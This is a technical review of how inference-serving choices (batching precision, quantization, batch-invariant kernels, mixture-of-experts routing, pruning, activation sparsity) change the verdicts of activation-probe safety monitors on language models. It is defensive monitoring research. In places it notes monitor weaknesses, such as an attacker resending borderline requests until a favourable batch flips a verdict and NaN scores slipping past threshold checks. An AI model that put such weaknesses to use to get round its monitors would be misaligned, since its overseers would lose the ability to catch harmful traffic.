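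Flipped verdicts show up even less in AUROC, which changed by at most 0.05 points. The share of positives caught at a 1% false-positive rate changed by at most 0.34 points. This is good news for an operator who cares only about how much harmful traffic the monitor catches overall, because the monitor gained about as many correct verdicts as it lost. Individual verdicts matter more when an auditor tries to reproduce a decision, a user appeals against one, or an attacker can resend a borderline request until the server happens to run it in a favourable batch. Khatri recommends that evaluations report agreement example by example, as the flip rate does.

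### When fp16 fails outright

Gemma-3-4B doesn't work in fp16. Some of its activations exceed fp16's maximum of 65,504, overflow to infinity, and become "not a number" (NaN) in later arithmetic. In Khatri's fp16 runs of the model, all the logits and all the activations from the middle, three-quarter and last layers were NaN, on every dataset and at every batch size. Khatri excluded these runs from the results, so the reassuring figures above don't cover them.

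A NaN score is worse for a monitor than a wrong number, because under standard floating-point rules any test of whether NaN exceeds a threshold is false. A monitor that flags scores above τ would therefore never flag a NaN. If the whole model is producing NaNs, its output will be nonsense and the operator would soon notice. A monitor should still check that each score is finite, and treat a NaN as a missing activation rather than a harmless verdict.

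### How far Khatri's results extend

Khatri tested batches of 4 to 16 short texts, which are small for a commercial server. Larger or constantly changing batches, or a model spread over several GPUs, may lead the engine to use kernels that Khatri didn't test. The study includes no mixture-of-experts model, no quantized weights and no model above 8 billion parameters. Khatri also trained each probe only once, so the study can't show how many verdicts would change if the probe were retrained with another random seed.

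The tasks are a bigger limitation, because spam and film reviews are easy to classify and most examples lie far from the decision boundary. Safety monitors must detect subtler things at stricter thresholds, so Khatri expects them to be more sensitive to bf16 noise. The noise itself should be about the same in other dense models of similar size, but the flip rates could well be higher.

### Batch-invariant kernels

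Fp32 removed the flips in Khatri's tests, but it doubles the memory for weights and activations. A batch-invariant kernel addresses the cause by adding up each request's numbers in the same order, regardless of the other requests in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, released a set of these kernels in September 2025, and LMSYS built SGLang's deterministic mode on them. In the test that had produced three or four different replies to one prompt, the deterministic mode always produced only one.

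The kernels alone aren't enough, because the engine also cuts long prompts, and where it cuts one can depend on the lengths of other prompts in the same step. LMSYS gives the example of two 6,000-token prompts, a limit of 8,192 tokens per step, and an attention kernel that sums keys in groups of 2,048. Ordinary scheduling would put all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second into one step, which cuts the second prompt's second group after 144 tokens. The deterministic mode cuts only at multiples of 2,048.

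Determinism costs speed, because a kernel with a fixed order can't adapt to the load:

- LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34% for Qwen3-8B on one GPU, against 61.5% for the version from Thinking Machines.
- Xin and colleagues tested two larger models on four GPUs. SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per output token as the standard settings, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long.
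- In *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed deterministic output forced ten others onto the slow kernels, and throughput fell by 56%. An operator would therefore gain little by reserving the mode for sensitive conversations that share a batch with ordinary ones.

Newer designs add much less overhead. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels already add in a fixed order, and that the batch affects the result only by changing which of these kernels the engine uses. Their system, Detent, fixes the values that determine which kernel is used, and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings. *CoRun* (2026) keeps more of the standard kernels and pads batches to a fixed shape, because a kernel splits its sums the same way whenever the shape is the same. DeepSeek wrote batch-invariant kernels for its model, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead during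 decode as negligible.

SGLang's mode supported only dense models at its release. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a mode, still in beta, that vLLM has validated on mixture-of-experts models, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, and on some models with 4-bit weights.

Khatri recommends batch-invariant decoding for monitors that read replies, but didn't test it. It should stop server load from changing a reply and therefore the monitor's verdict. It doesn't make the server's activations equal to those from a research setup with other kernels. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying inference, points out that exact reproduction also requires the same hardware and inference software, while real deployments often mix several kinds of GPU. An engineer who wants a probe's training activations to match those in deployment would have to collect them with the serving kernels. Xin and colleagues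 achieved something close to this in reinforcement learning. Their training program recomputed the log-probability of every token a server had generated and matched each one bit for bit.

Khatri also suggests running the finished reply through the model again in a fixed configuration and probing that pass. The same text then always gets the same verdict, but the second pass takes extra compute, and the verdict comes too late to stop the reply.

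The overhead of either method is hardly justified for a prompt monitor, since batching flipped only 0.14% of its verdicts. For a reply monitor, most flips occur because the reply itself changed, and the monitor still reads the text the user receives. Batch invariance seems most valuable for audits and for comparing serving setups, where a tester needs identical text to detect other differences.

### What quantization changes

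Weight quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits, usually eight or four, which saves memory and speeds up decoding. Four bits allow only 16 values. A simple method divides the weights into groups, finds the largest weight in each, and spaces the values evenly up to it. If the largest weight in a group is 0.7 and there are seven steps above zero, each step is 0.1, and a weight of 0.23 is rounded to 0.2. If the group also contains a weight of 7, each step is 1, and the 0.23 is rounded to 0.

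Better quantization methods limit this damage. GPTQ uses sample text to round a matrix's weights in sequence, adjusting the remaining weights to offset the error so far. AWQ reduces the rounding error in the weights that multiply the largest activations. NF4 places its 16 values closer together near zero, where most weights lie. Other schemes, such as SmoothQuant, quantize both weights and activations to eight bits.

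The error differs in kind from batching noise. Suppose the last matrix before the read point writes Wx into the residual stream, and quantization replaces W with W + E. Counting only this matrix, the probe's score changes by

w·(Ex) = (Eᵀw)·x.

E is the same for every token and every request, so tokens with similar inputs x get similar shifts, and averaging over tokens doesn't cancel them. But the shifts don't vary with the load, so an engineer can measure them once.

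Quantizing activations to eight bits can make one request's results depend on the other requests in its batch. Some engines compute the activation scale during inference, and a single scale may cover the whole batch. If the largest value in the batch is 10 and the format has 127 steps above zero, each step is about 0.08. If another user's request then adds a value of 500, each step grows to about 3.9 for every request in the batch.

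### Frozen probes on quantized models

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and tested them after twelve kinds of update, some quantization and some fine-tuning. Each probe used the last prompt token at one of six layers to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, or prompts that a model should refuse. The benchmark has five probes for each combination and 2,520 completed cells, where a cell is one probe tested after one update. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a big drop, and an AUROC below 0.70 as a failure.

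| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 or NF4 weights | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ or AWQ, Qwen only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations, Qwen only | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA (LoRA on an NF4 model) | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

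LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additional matrices, called adapters, and leaving the original weights alone. A server can apply an adapter during inference or merge it into the weights beforehand. The fine-tuning damaged the probes, and the choice between these two methods made almost no difference.

Of the 768 big drops in the benchmark, only 16 came from quantization. Duan's explanation is that quantization is designed to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning is meant to change it. Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered nearly all of the lost performance, so the information was still present, but in a somewhat different direction.

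Privacy probes were the most fragile, with big drops in 57% of their cells, against 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal. These rates combine all updates and mostly reflect fine-tuning. The privacy probes also started from the lowest AUROC, about 0.85, and two of the seven fine-tuning updates retrained how the model handles personal information.

*ProbeX* adds a case in which quantization alone seriously damaged a probe. Its developer found that 8-bit floating-point weights, an 8-bit key-value cache, AWQ and GPTQ all left the probes intact. Plain rounding to the nearest 4-bit value, without the corrections that GPTQ and AWQ make, cut the AUROC of the privacy probe at layer 20 by 0.23. AWQ and GPTQ also use four bits, so this is new evidence that the rounding method matters as much as the number of bits. The repository builds on Duan's methods, so it isn't a fully independent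 confirmation that privacy probes are fragile.

Even a good quantization method can make a probe less accurate. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) tested probes for unsafe prompts on two sizes of Qwen2.5. On the 7-billion-parameter model, NF4 lowered the AUROC of standard probes by 0.2 points. On the 3-billion-parameter model, NF4 lowered it by 3.6 points and INT8 by 2.3, averaged over six layers, and most of the loss was at one layer. If that layer accounted for all of the NF4 loss, its probe lost about 22 points. The test used the XSTest prompts, which Duan also used to test the refusal monitor, the most robust of Duan's four. Model size alone doesn't explain the result, because Duan's Gemma model is even smaller, and INT8 and NF4 seldom caused large drops on it.

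Bakker and Louizos also tested probes that describe each text by how far its activations lie from those of a fixed set of reference texts. These probes still lost 2.6 points under NF4 when they used one layer at a time, but lost only 0.3 when they used all six layers together. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from combining layers. This would favour designs like Anthropic's all-layer probe, although nobody has publicly tested that probe on a quantized model.

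These results justify a quick check of each probe at its own layer after quantization, rather than a full retraining. But they rest mainly on AUROC, which doesn't measure whether the old threshold still works and is a poor guide to performance at strict thresholds. Across all of Duan's updates, the harmfulness probes lost a median of 0.024 in AUROC but 10 percentage points of recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Duan doesn't report that recall separately for quantization.

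Most of the evidence also comes from probes on prompts. In a check on 12 cells, Duan found that probes on the model's responses lost 0.082 in AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes on the prompts. If probes on responses generally lose more, the quantization figures understate the loss for monitors that read responses.

### What to expect when a server skips or reroutes computation

The results for rounding don't put an upper bound on the damage from skipping computation. Batching noise in bf16 was about 1% of an activation's length. For a rough comparison, suppose 32 layers each added an update of the same length, at right angles to all the others. Skipping one layer would then move the final activation by about 18% of its length. Real layers' updates are less uniform, but the change is still about an order of magnitude larger than batching noise, and unlike that noise, it isn't random.

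Activation sparsity that drops only the smallest terms of a sum is similar to coarse rounding, so Duan's quantization results are a reasonable first guess for it. Early exit has no counterpart in the experiments so far, since every probe in them received an activation. Some methods retrain the model to tolerate missing layers or terms. This is a form of fine-tuning, so the closest available evidence is the fine-tuning result, with big drops in 43% to 54% of cells.

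The finding about diverging text should apply to any technique that changes the logits even slightly. In a mixture-of-experts model, small numerical changes can also change the outcome of near-ties inside the network, because a router picks the highest-scoring experts for each token at many layers. The 2.1% of first tokens that changed in bf16 is probably a better guide to how often these choices change than the 0.14% of probe verdicts that did.

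## Reading activations in mixture-of-experts models

The frozen-probe tests by Khatri, Duan and the ProbeX developer all used dense models, but most large open models are no longer dense. When Li and Wicker (2026) wrote *Variational Routing*, every non-proprietary model in the top fifty of LMArena's text leaderboard was a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Each layer of such a model has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A rounding error that would barely move an activation in a dense model can therefore change which experts process the token.

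### How an MoE layer computes its output

The MoE design replaces only the feed-forward network, and attention works as before. Let u be a token's residual stream after attention, and x the normalized copy of it that the layer takes as input. The router is a matrix R with one row per expert. The layer then computes:

1. z = R·x, which gives each expert a score, its router logit
2. p = softmax(z), which turns the logits into positive shares that add up to 1
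3. S = the k experts with the largest shares (the "top k")
4. gₑ = pₑ / (sum of the shares in S), the gate weight of each chosen expert
5. h = u + Σ gₑ·fₑ(x), summed over the experts in S

Here fₑ is the network of expert e, and h is the activation that a probe reads. Some models also have shared experts, which process every token and add their outputs in step 5. Some engines pick the top k before applying the softmax instead of after. As Li (2025) explains in *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, softmax preserves the order of the logits, so both methods choose the same experts.

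Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model used in several of the studies below, has 48 MoE layers with 128 experts each, and routes each token to eight experts per layer. In one layer, the eight gate weights might be 0.30, 0.20, 0.14, 0.10, 0.09, 0.07, 0.06 and 0.04. The server doesn't run the other 120 experts in that layer for that token.

### Three places to read

A monitor could read the residual stream, the output of one expert, or the router's logits and choices. Only the residual stream has the same form for every token at every layer. All experts write into it, so the probe receives 2,048 numbers in the same order no matter which eight experts ran. The probe needs no information about the routing, and pooling over tokens works as it does in a dense model.

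An expert produces output only for the tokens the router sends to it. If the load is even, that is one token in 16, so a monitor on a single expert would cover about six tokens of a 100-token prompt. Covering every token would take a separate probe for each of the 6,144 experts (128 in each of 48 layers), because each expert has its own weights and may not represent harmfulness along the same direction. If a small numerical change sends a token to a different expert, the monitor loses its reading for that token. A fused kernel may also sum the experts' outputs before writing anything to memory, which would leave no individual output to read.

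The router computes logits for every token, so a probe that reads them always has an input. But expert numbers don't correspond across layers, so expert 7 in layer 12 is unrelated to expert 7 in layer 13. The logits also carry less information than the residual stream. In *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026) point out that adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the routing, so a router with 128 experts can respond to at most 127 directions in the residual stream. If a harmfulness probe in Qwen3-30B-A3B uses a direction outside those 127, that layer's routing can't reveal what the probe measures. The list of chosen experts carries even less information because it omits the size of the logits.

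### Probes trained on MoE models

Probes work on MoE models. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) trained probes on the MoE models gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B and on the dense Llama-3.2-3B. Their probes summarize the tokens within each layer and then combine the layers. On safety and sentiment benchmarks, the probes beat a method that reuses only the model's output logits and were competitive with much larger dedicated classifiers. They report that these findings hold for both MoE and dense models.

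A plain linear probe can work too. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) had GPT-5.5 label each sentence or clause of 330 maths solutions by Qwen3-30B-A3B with one of six kinds of reasoning, such as planning or checking earlier work. They then trained probes to predict the label from a single token's activation. The probe on the best layer of the residual stream reached a macro-F1 of 0.658, where 1 is perfect and always guessing the most common label gives 0.096.

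Less public evidence exists on probes for deception and misuse in large MoE models. vLLM-Lens can run lie-detection probes on Kimi-K2.5, an MoE model, which shows that activations can be extracted at this scale but not that the probes are accurate. *RouteScan* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists Gemini among the commercial MoE families, so the misuse probes that Google deployed after the work of Kramár and colleagues presumably read activations from an MoE model.

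None of these studies trains a probe under one routing and then runs it unchanged under another, so their results don't show whether a probe still works when routing changes between training and serving, and they don't provide a flip rate for MoE models. These and other studies have measured how often the routing changes, which gives a rough idea of the risk.

### How a near-tie swaps one expert for another

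Labzin and colleagues define the routing margin as the gap between the last expert chosen and the first one left out:

γ = z(k) − z(k+1),

where z(k) is the k-th largest logit. If every logit changes by less than γ/2, the chosen set stays the same. The factor of one half is there because the two logits can move towards each other. Suppose the eighth expert in a layer has a logit of 1.30 and the ninth has 1.28. The margin is 0.02, so errors below 0.01 are harmless. If one logit falls by 0.011 and the other rises by 0.011, the ninth expert replaces the eighth.

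A larger error needn't cause a swap, since both logits may move the same way. The exact condition for expert j to overtake expert i is

(rⱼ − rᵢ)·d > zᵢ − zⱼ,

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the experts' rows in the router matrix and d is the change in the router's input. This has the same form as the condition for a probe's verdict to flip, or for the model to pick a different token. But a token meets the routing condition at every MoE layer, which is 48 times in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

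In a dense layer, halving a small perturbation roughly halves its effect. But when a perturbation makes the router swap one expert for another, the size of the effect depends on the gate weight and on how much the two experts' outputs differ. It is the same whether the router logits moved by 0.011 or 0.0001.

Li and Wicker tested how easily random noise changes which experts are selected. They added noise to the activations just before attention, one layer at a time, so that disturbances in early layers couldn't build up. They compared the experts selected with and without noise using Jaccard similarity, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. For a Qwen MoE model with a standard router, the average similarity was 0.938 at a noise level of 0.001, 0.614 at 0.005 and 0.532 at 0.010. In a layer-by-layer test on another model, Granite-MoE-3B, the first two layers were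 among the least stable, along with a few groups of later layers.

These noise levels are much larger than they look. In Li and Wicker's method, a level of 0.001 adds noise to each coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.1% of the whole vector's length. Over 2,048 coordinates, this adds up to about 4.5% of the vector's length, because √2,048 is about 45. The other two levels come to about 23% and 45%, while Khatri's batching noise in bf16 was about 1%. The experiment shows that routers are sensitive, but the fall to 0.532 does not predict what happens when a server changes its batch size.

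### How often two engines choose different experts

Reinforcement learning provides better evidence on realistic noise. Many training systems generate text with a fast inference engine, then run the same text through a separate training engine to compute the update. The two engines use the same weights but different kernels, much like the research setup where a probe is developed and the server where it is deployed.

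In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 maths problems in SGLang, then ran the same text through the training engine Megatron. About 10% of routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. If each decision had an independent 10% chance of differing, over 99% of tokens would be affected, so the differences must be somewhat concentrated in particular tokens.

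The previous section suggested the 2.1% of first tokens that changed in Khatri's bf16 tests as a guide to how often routing would change. Routing changed between these two engines at about five times that rate, although switching engines may well cause larger errors than changing the batch size. The comparison also included the prompt tokens, so even a prompt monitor, whose text never diverges, may read activations from different experts depending on the engine.

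To see how much these changes matter, Ma and colleagues recorded the experts that SGLang had chosen and forced Megatron to use the same ones, a method they call rollout routing replay. They measured the difference between the engines' output probabilities by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

| Comparison of SGLang with Megatron | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (MoE), each engine routes for itself | 0.00154 |
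| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Megatron replays SGLang's routing | 0.00075 |
| Qwen3-8B (dense) | 0.00064 |

Replay removed about half of the MoE model's divergence, bringing it close to the dense model's. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small disturbance, so expert changes and ordinary rounding seem to contribute about equally on average.

Some tokens differed far more than the average. Tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two between the engines were about ten times as common in the MoE model as in the dense one, and replay removed most of that excess. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. Errors in the output logits stayed small and bounded in their dense model. Most were just as small in their MoE model, but a few were very large, and these became more common as the engines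 disagreed at more layers. Such rare, large errors are a problem for a monitor that keeps the highest score in a text.

Routing records take little storage. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a training system with an option to make SGLang return the chosen experts along with the generated tokens, using one 32-bit integer for each chosen expert in each layer. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this is 1,536 bytes per token, less than half the size of one layer's activation in a 16-bit format. Someone moving a probe to a new engine could replay the recorded routing and check whether a shift in the probe's scores disappears. If it does, a change of experts caused the shift, not ordinary rounding. Batch-invariant kernels should also keep routing stable when the load on one engine changes.

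### What one swap does to a probe's score

Take the layer with the eight gate weights given earlier, and suppose that the eighth and ninth experts are nearly tied, so that either would get a gate weight of 0.04. For illustration, let the activation have length 100 and each expert's output length 10, with the outputs of different experts at right angles. If the ninth expert replaces the eighth, the activation changes by

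d = 0.04 · (f₉(x) − f₈(x)).

The difference between the two outputs has length 14.1, so d has length 0.57. The other gate weights hardly change, because the new expert's logit is almost the same as the old one's. If a probe's weight vector w has length 1, its score can change by at most 0.57. If the eighth expert's output had a component of 3 along w and the ninth's had none, the score would fall by 0.12. That would flip a verdict with a margin of 0.1 but not one with a margin of 0.5.

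Under these assumptions, a single swap adds less than the 1% from bf16 batching noise. Ma and colleagues found about six routing differences per token on average. Six swaps in unrelated directions would add up to 0.57 × √6, or about 1.4, which is similar to the rounding noise. This fits the KL figures, though the length of 10 is only an assumption.

The result depends heavily on the gate weight. The expert that drops out has the lowest logit of those chosen, so a model that picks many experts usually loses one with little weight. In a model that picks two, the weight could be close to 0.5 and the shift about 7. In a model that picks only one, a near-tie swaps the layer's entire routed output, and the shift is 14.1.

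In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) argue that the lower-ranked experts hardly matter. They studied DeepSeekMoE, which routes each token to six of 64 experts and also has two shared ones. They added the top expert's output to the residual stream and compared the result with the residual stream plus the output of all six. The cosine similarity was as high as 0.95 in some layers. Using one expert instead of six raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, by only 5%.

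That is encouraging for next-token prediction, but for a probe, a cosine of 0.95 is not close. Two vectors at that angle differ by at least 31% of their length, roughly thirty times the batching noise. Both vectors also include the residual stream, which makes them more similar than the expert outputs alone. The result therefore doesn't show that a probe could do without the other five experts, although it is compatible with the sixth contributing little.

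*Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides more relevant evidence. It added noise to the router logits of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the version without further training, which changes the routing but leaves the rest of the arithmetic alone. As the noise grew, the model's preferred next token fell in rank and its answers became more varied and often less accurate. Keeping the highest-ranked experts fixed and letting noise choose the rest from a shortlist of plausible candidates prevented the worst disruption. Serving noise mostly swaps experts near the cutoff, so it should resemble this milder version.

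Shifts that are small on average, with a few large ones, would cause little trouble for a monitor that averages over many tokens and uses a moderate threshold, but more for one that takes the maximum score and flags only 0.1% of traffic. Both predictions are based on output probabilities and invented vector lengths, but existing replay tools would make it easy to test them directly on a probe.

### Fewer, merged, pruned and overloaded experts

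Operators can deliberately change the routing in an MoE model to save compute or memory. They can lower k, the number of experts run per token, or skip experts whose gate weight is small. Pruning deletes experts permanently, and the router then picks from those that remain. Merging replaces several experts with one that approximates them all. A capacity limit caps the number of tokens an expert processes in one batch, and tokens over the limit skip that expert.

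The table applies these changes to the same illustrative layer. The pruning row assumes that the ninth expert is again nearly tied with the eighth.

| Change | Shift in the activation (length 100) |
|---|---|
| The ninth expert replaces the eighth | 0.6 |
| The server keeps four of the eight experts and rescales their weights | 1.9 |
| The server keeps only the top expert and rescales its weight to 1 | 7.6 |
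| The server keeps only the top expert at its old weight of 0.30 | 3.0 |
| Pruning removes the second expert, and the ninth joins the set | 2.2 |
| Merging replaces the second expert's output with the average of its own and an unchosen expert's | 1.4 |
| A capacity limit removes the second expert without rescaling | 2.0 |
| Capacity limits remove all eight | 4.2 |

Rescaling can matter more than the number of experts. In this example, keeping one expert at full weight moves the activation further than removing all the experts, because eight outputs at right angles partly average out, leaving a combined output smaller than a single one at full weight. Real experts' outputs probably overlap, which would make most of these numbers smaller.

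Each figure is for one layer, but a lower k affects every layer and every token. If the shifts from keeping four experts pointed in unrelated directions, they would add up over 48 layers to about 13% of the activation's length, not counting how later layers respond. The total may be larger, because leaving out the lower-ranked experts always removes the same kind of contribution. But the shift is as repeatable as a quantization error, so retraining the probe on the modified model may correct it, as it did after fine-tuning in Duan's tests.

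A model's activations and text can change even when its benchmark score is stable. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng switched off selected experts in four models, mostly ones associated with planning, to stop the models from repeatedly checking their answers. The replies became shorter by a median of 30.4%, while accuracy never fell by more than half a percentage point. When they switched off the same number of random experts instead, the replies became longer in 14 of 16 tests. Pruning could therefore substantially change the text that a reply monitor reads, even if the operator's accuracy tests show no change.

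An operator who prunes the experts that sample text rarely uses may remove some that matter for other text. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) found that the experts a model uses on the prompt don't predict the ones it uses while generating. In deeper layers, prompts on unrelated subjects could activate the same experts, yet experts unused during the prompt mattered during generation. Those experts would look dispensable in a sample made up of prompts. Harmful requests are also likely to be rare in sample text, so pruning could damage the signal a misuse probe needs while performance on ordinary traffic looks fine.

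Some evidence suggests that a few experts can affect safety behaviour. In a university course project, *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, Siddiky (2026) switched off five of the 256 experts in Mixtral 8x7B (eight per layer). The number of refusals to 100 harmful prompts fell from 24 to 14. When five experts chosen by another method were switched off, it fell from 34 to 22. The unmodified model's refusals differed by ten between the two experiments, about as much as the drops themselves, so the sizes of the drops aren't reliable.

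Capacity limits are the hardest of these changes for a monitor to detect, because their effect depends on the other requests in the batch. Suppose a server processes 1,024 tokens together in a model that picks eight of 128 experts for each token. Each expert is assigned 64 tokens on average. If the limit is 80 and the router assigns 100 tokens to the same expert, 20 of them aren't processed by it. The same prompt might keep all its experts when traffic is light and lose some when it is heavy. The probe still receives an activation for every token, so a coverage count wouldn't reveal the missing experts. A log of the router's choices wouldn't reveal them either if the server applies the limit after routing.

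### Monitors that read the routing itself

Since routing depends on the residual stream, a monitor could read the routing instead. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng compared the two for classifying their six kinds of reasoning. A probe on the logits of the best single router layer reached a macro-F1 of 0.608, compared with 0.658 for the best layer of the residual stream. Nine router layers together reached 0.659 with 1,152 numbers, a little over half the width of the residual stream. In a separate test on whole sentences and clauses, routing scored 0.709 and a classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.566, so the routing probe wasn't merely recognizing words.

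Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Trace*, used routing to reconstruct a more detailed readout. They described each hidden state of a reasoning model by 64 numbers, with labels such as "caution" and "arithmetic", then trained a linear map to estimate those numbers from how much each expert in three layers had contributed. When the numbers were averaged over a whole solution, the median correlation between estimate and original was between 0.69 and 0.86, depending on the model and its settings, but it was below 0.5 for single tokens. On gpt-oss-20b, the estimates kept at least 95% of the original numbers' benefit in predicting whether an answer would be correct.

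Their timings weaken the argument that reading routing adds less overhead than reading activations. Generating a token took 38.4 milliseconds. Recording the gate weights added 0.07 milliseconds and a hook on the hidden state added 0.09, both within the measurement noise. Routing was easier to access in practice because their software already returned it but not the activations. An operator who can extract the residual stream with similar overhead has little reason to use routing to approximate it. The readout also tracks reasoning, and Chen and colleagues didn't test it for harmful content. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) has a similar aim and tries to turn routing into a measure of confidence for each reasoning step.

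RouteScan, a system by Lv and colleagues, looks for harmful requests by counting the GPU threads that each expert uses during prefill, without reading the prompt or the activations. The thread count rises in proportion to the number of tokens the expert receives, and a linear classifier scores the pattern of counts. The system is meant to let an outside auditor check a company's traffic without seeing what users wrote. In a test on synthetic medical prompts, an attacker with the same thread counts couldn't recover any exact name, date or other sensitive detail.

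Lv and colleagues tested four open MoE models on two types of GPU, each time holding out one set of harmful prompts from training. The AUROC was high, from 0.919 to 0.999, but the test was easier than live traffic. Each harmless prompt had the same wording as a harmful one with the harmful terms replaced, so a classifier could do well by detecting particular words. This is quite plausible because Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick expect routing in early layers to depend mainly on the word itself. In the jailbreak tests, only the harmful prompts came in an attack wrapper, so recognizing the wrapper would have been enough.

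The threshold was less reliable than the ranking. On one kind of jailbreak absent from the classifier's training data, the AUROC was 0.954 but accuracy at the fixed threshold was 84.7%. Lv and colleagues calibrate the scores separately for each combination of model and hardware, and don't report performance at the strict false-positive rates that live monitoring requires.

Siddiky's results for Mixtral look much less promising. Harmful and harmless prompts used the experts in nearly the same way, with 80% of the routing going to 174 of the 256 experts for harmful prompts and 176 for harmless ones. But Siddiky used only ten prompts in each group and compared overall usage without training a classifier. The lack of a classifier matters because in RouteScan's data, harmful and harmless prompts overlapped heavily when Lv and colleagues plotted them without using the labels, but a direction fitted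 with the labels separated them well. Mixtral may also be a poor model for this purpose, since its experts specialize unusually little, according to Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick.

Similar routing is weak evidence that two requests are alike, which is a basic weakness for monitoring. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick show that tokens with similar hidden states must get similar router logits, but tokens with very different hidden states can be sent to the same experts. Routing on the prompt also doesn't predict routing during generation, so a monitor that reads routing only during prefill, as RouteScan does, can't be expected to anticipate a harmful reply.

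Serving changes also affect routing monitors more than they affect a probe on the residual stream. When two experts are nearly tied, a tiny error hardly changes their logits at that layer but reverses which one is chosen. A monitor that reads logits should therefore be steadier than one that counts choices, although averaging over a long prompt makes both steadier. Lowering k from eight to four halves the choices, and pruning experts leaves some of the monitor's inputs permanently at zero. After either change, the engineer would have to retrain the monitor.

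RouteScan's thread counts have two further problems on a busy server. When an expert processes tokens from several users in one batch, its thread count covers all of them, so the operator would have to run each prompt's prefill separately or find a way to divide the count. And if the server loads the start of a prompt from a cache, the experts don't process those tokens, so the count omits them. Ma and colleagues propose storing the router's choices alongside the cached keys and values. This would supply the missing routing data to a monitor that reads the choices from software, but not to one that counts threads.

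## Activation sparsity and early exit

A mixture-of-experts model leaves most of its network idle by design, but a server can also make an ordinary dense model skip work that it would do in a research setup. Under activation sparsity, every layer still runs, but the server ignores the smaller activations. Under early exit and layer skipping, the server skips whole layers for some tokens. Nobody seems to have published a test of a frozen probe under either technique, so predictions about monitors have to rest on arithmetic and experiments with similar changes.

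### How a server chooses which neurons to drop

A feed-forward network first computes a long list of intermediate values, one per neuron. Qwen3-8B has 12,288 neurons in each layer. In most current models, the value of neuron i is

sᵢ = uᵢ · SiLU(gᵢ),

where uᵢ and gᵢ are two different weighted sums of the layer's input, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero. Each neuron also has a fixed vector cᵢ, stored in a matrix named W_down. The network multiplies each vector by its neuron's value and writes the total, Σ sᵢcᵢ, into the residual stream. If sᵢ is close to zero, leaving out neuron i hardly changes the total, and the server saves the time it would take to fetch that neuron's weights from memory.

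Older models used a function that turns every negative number into zero, and about 95% of their neuron values were zero. Deja Vu, a 2023 method, trained a small extra network to predict which neurons would be active. Skipping a neuron whose value is zero causes no error, and the predictor could leave a safety margin by keeping more neurons than were active. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the predictor keeps 20% of the neurons when only 5% are active.

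Newer models produce few exact zeros, so newer methods drop small values and accept some error. CATS drops neurons with a small SiLU(gᵢ), and COUNTDOWN drops those with a small uᵢ. TEAL (Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues) zeroes any number between −t and t in the input of every weight matrix, including those in attention. An engineer sets the threshold t in advance so that a chosen share of the numbers falls in that range on generic text. *Prox* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a low-compute 4-bit estimate of every sᵢ to pick the neurons, then computes the chosen ones with the original weights.

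They compared all four methods on six benchmarks. Qwen3-8B averages 76.1 when it runs in full.

| Method | 40% of feed-forward work skipped | 60% skipped | 70% skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATS | 59.6 | 27.6 | – |
| COUNTDOWN | 73.6 | 56.8 | – |
| TEAL | 76.1 | 71.4 | 63.3 |
| Prox | 75.7 | 73.3 | 68.6 |

TEAL and Prox are mainly meant for decoding. When the model generates text, TEAL does not sparsify the prompt's activations, so a monitor on the prompt would read ordinary activations and only a monitor on the reply would be affected. In tests that did apply TEAL to the prompt, most of the damage came from sparsifying the first few tokens, which later tokens attend to heavily.

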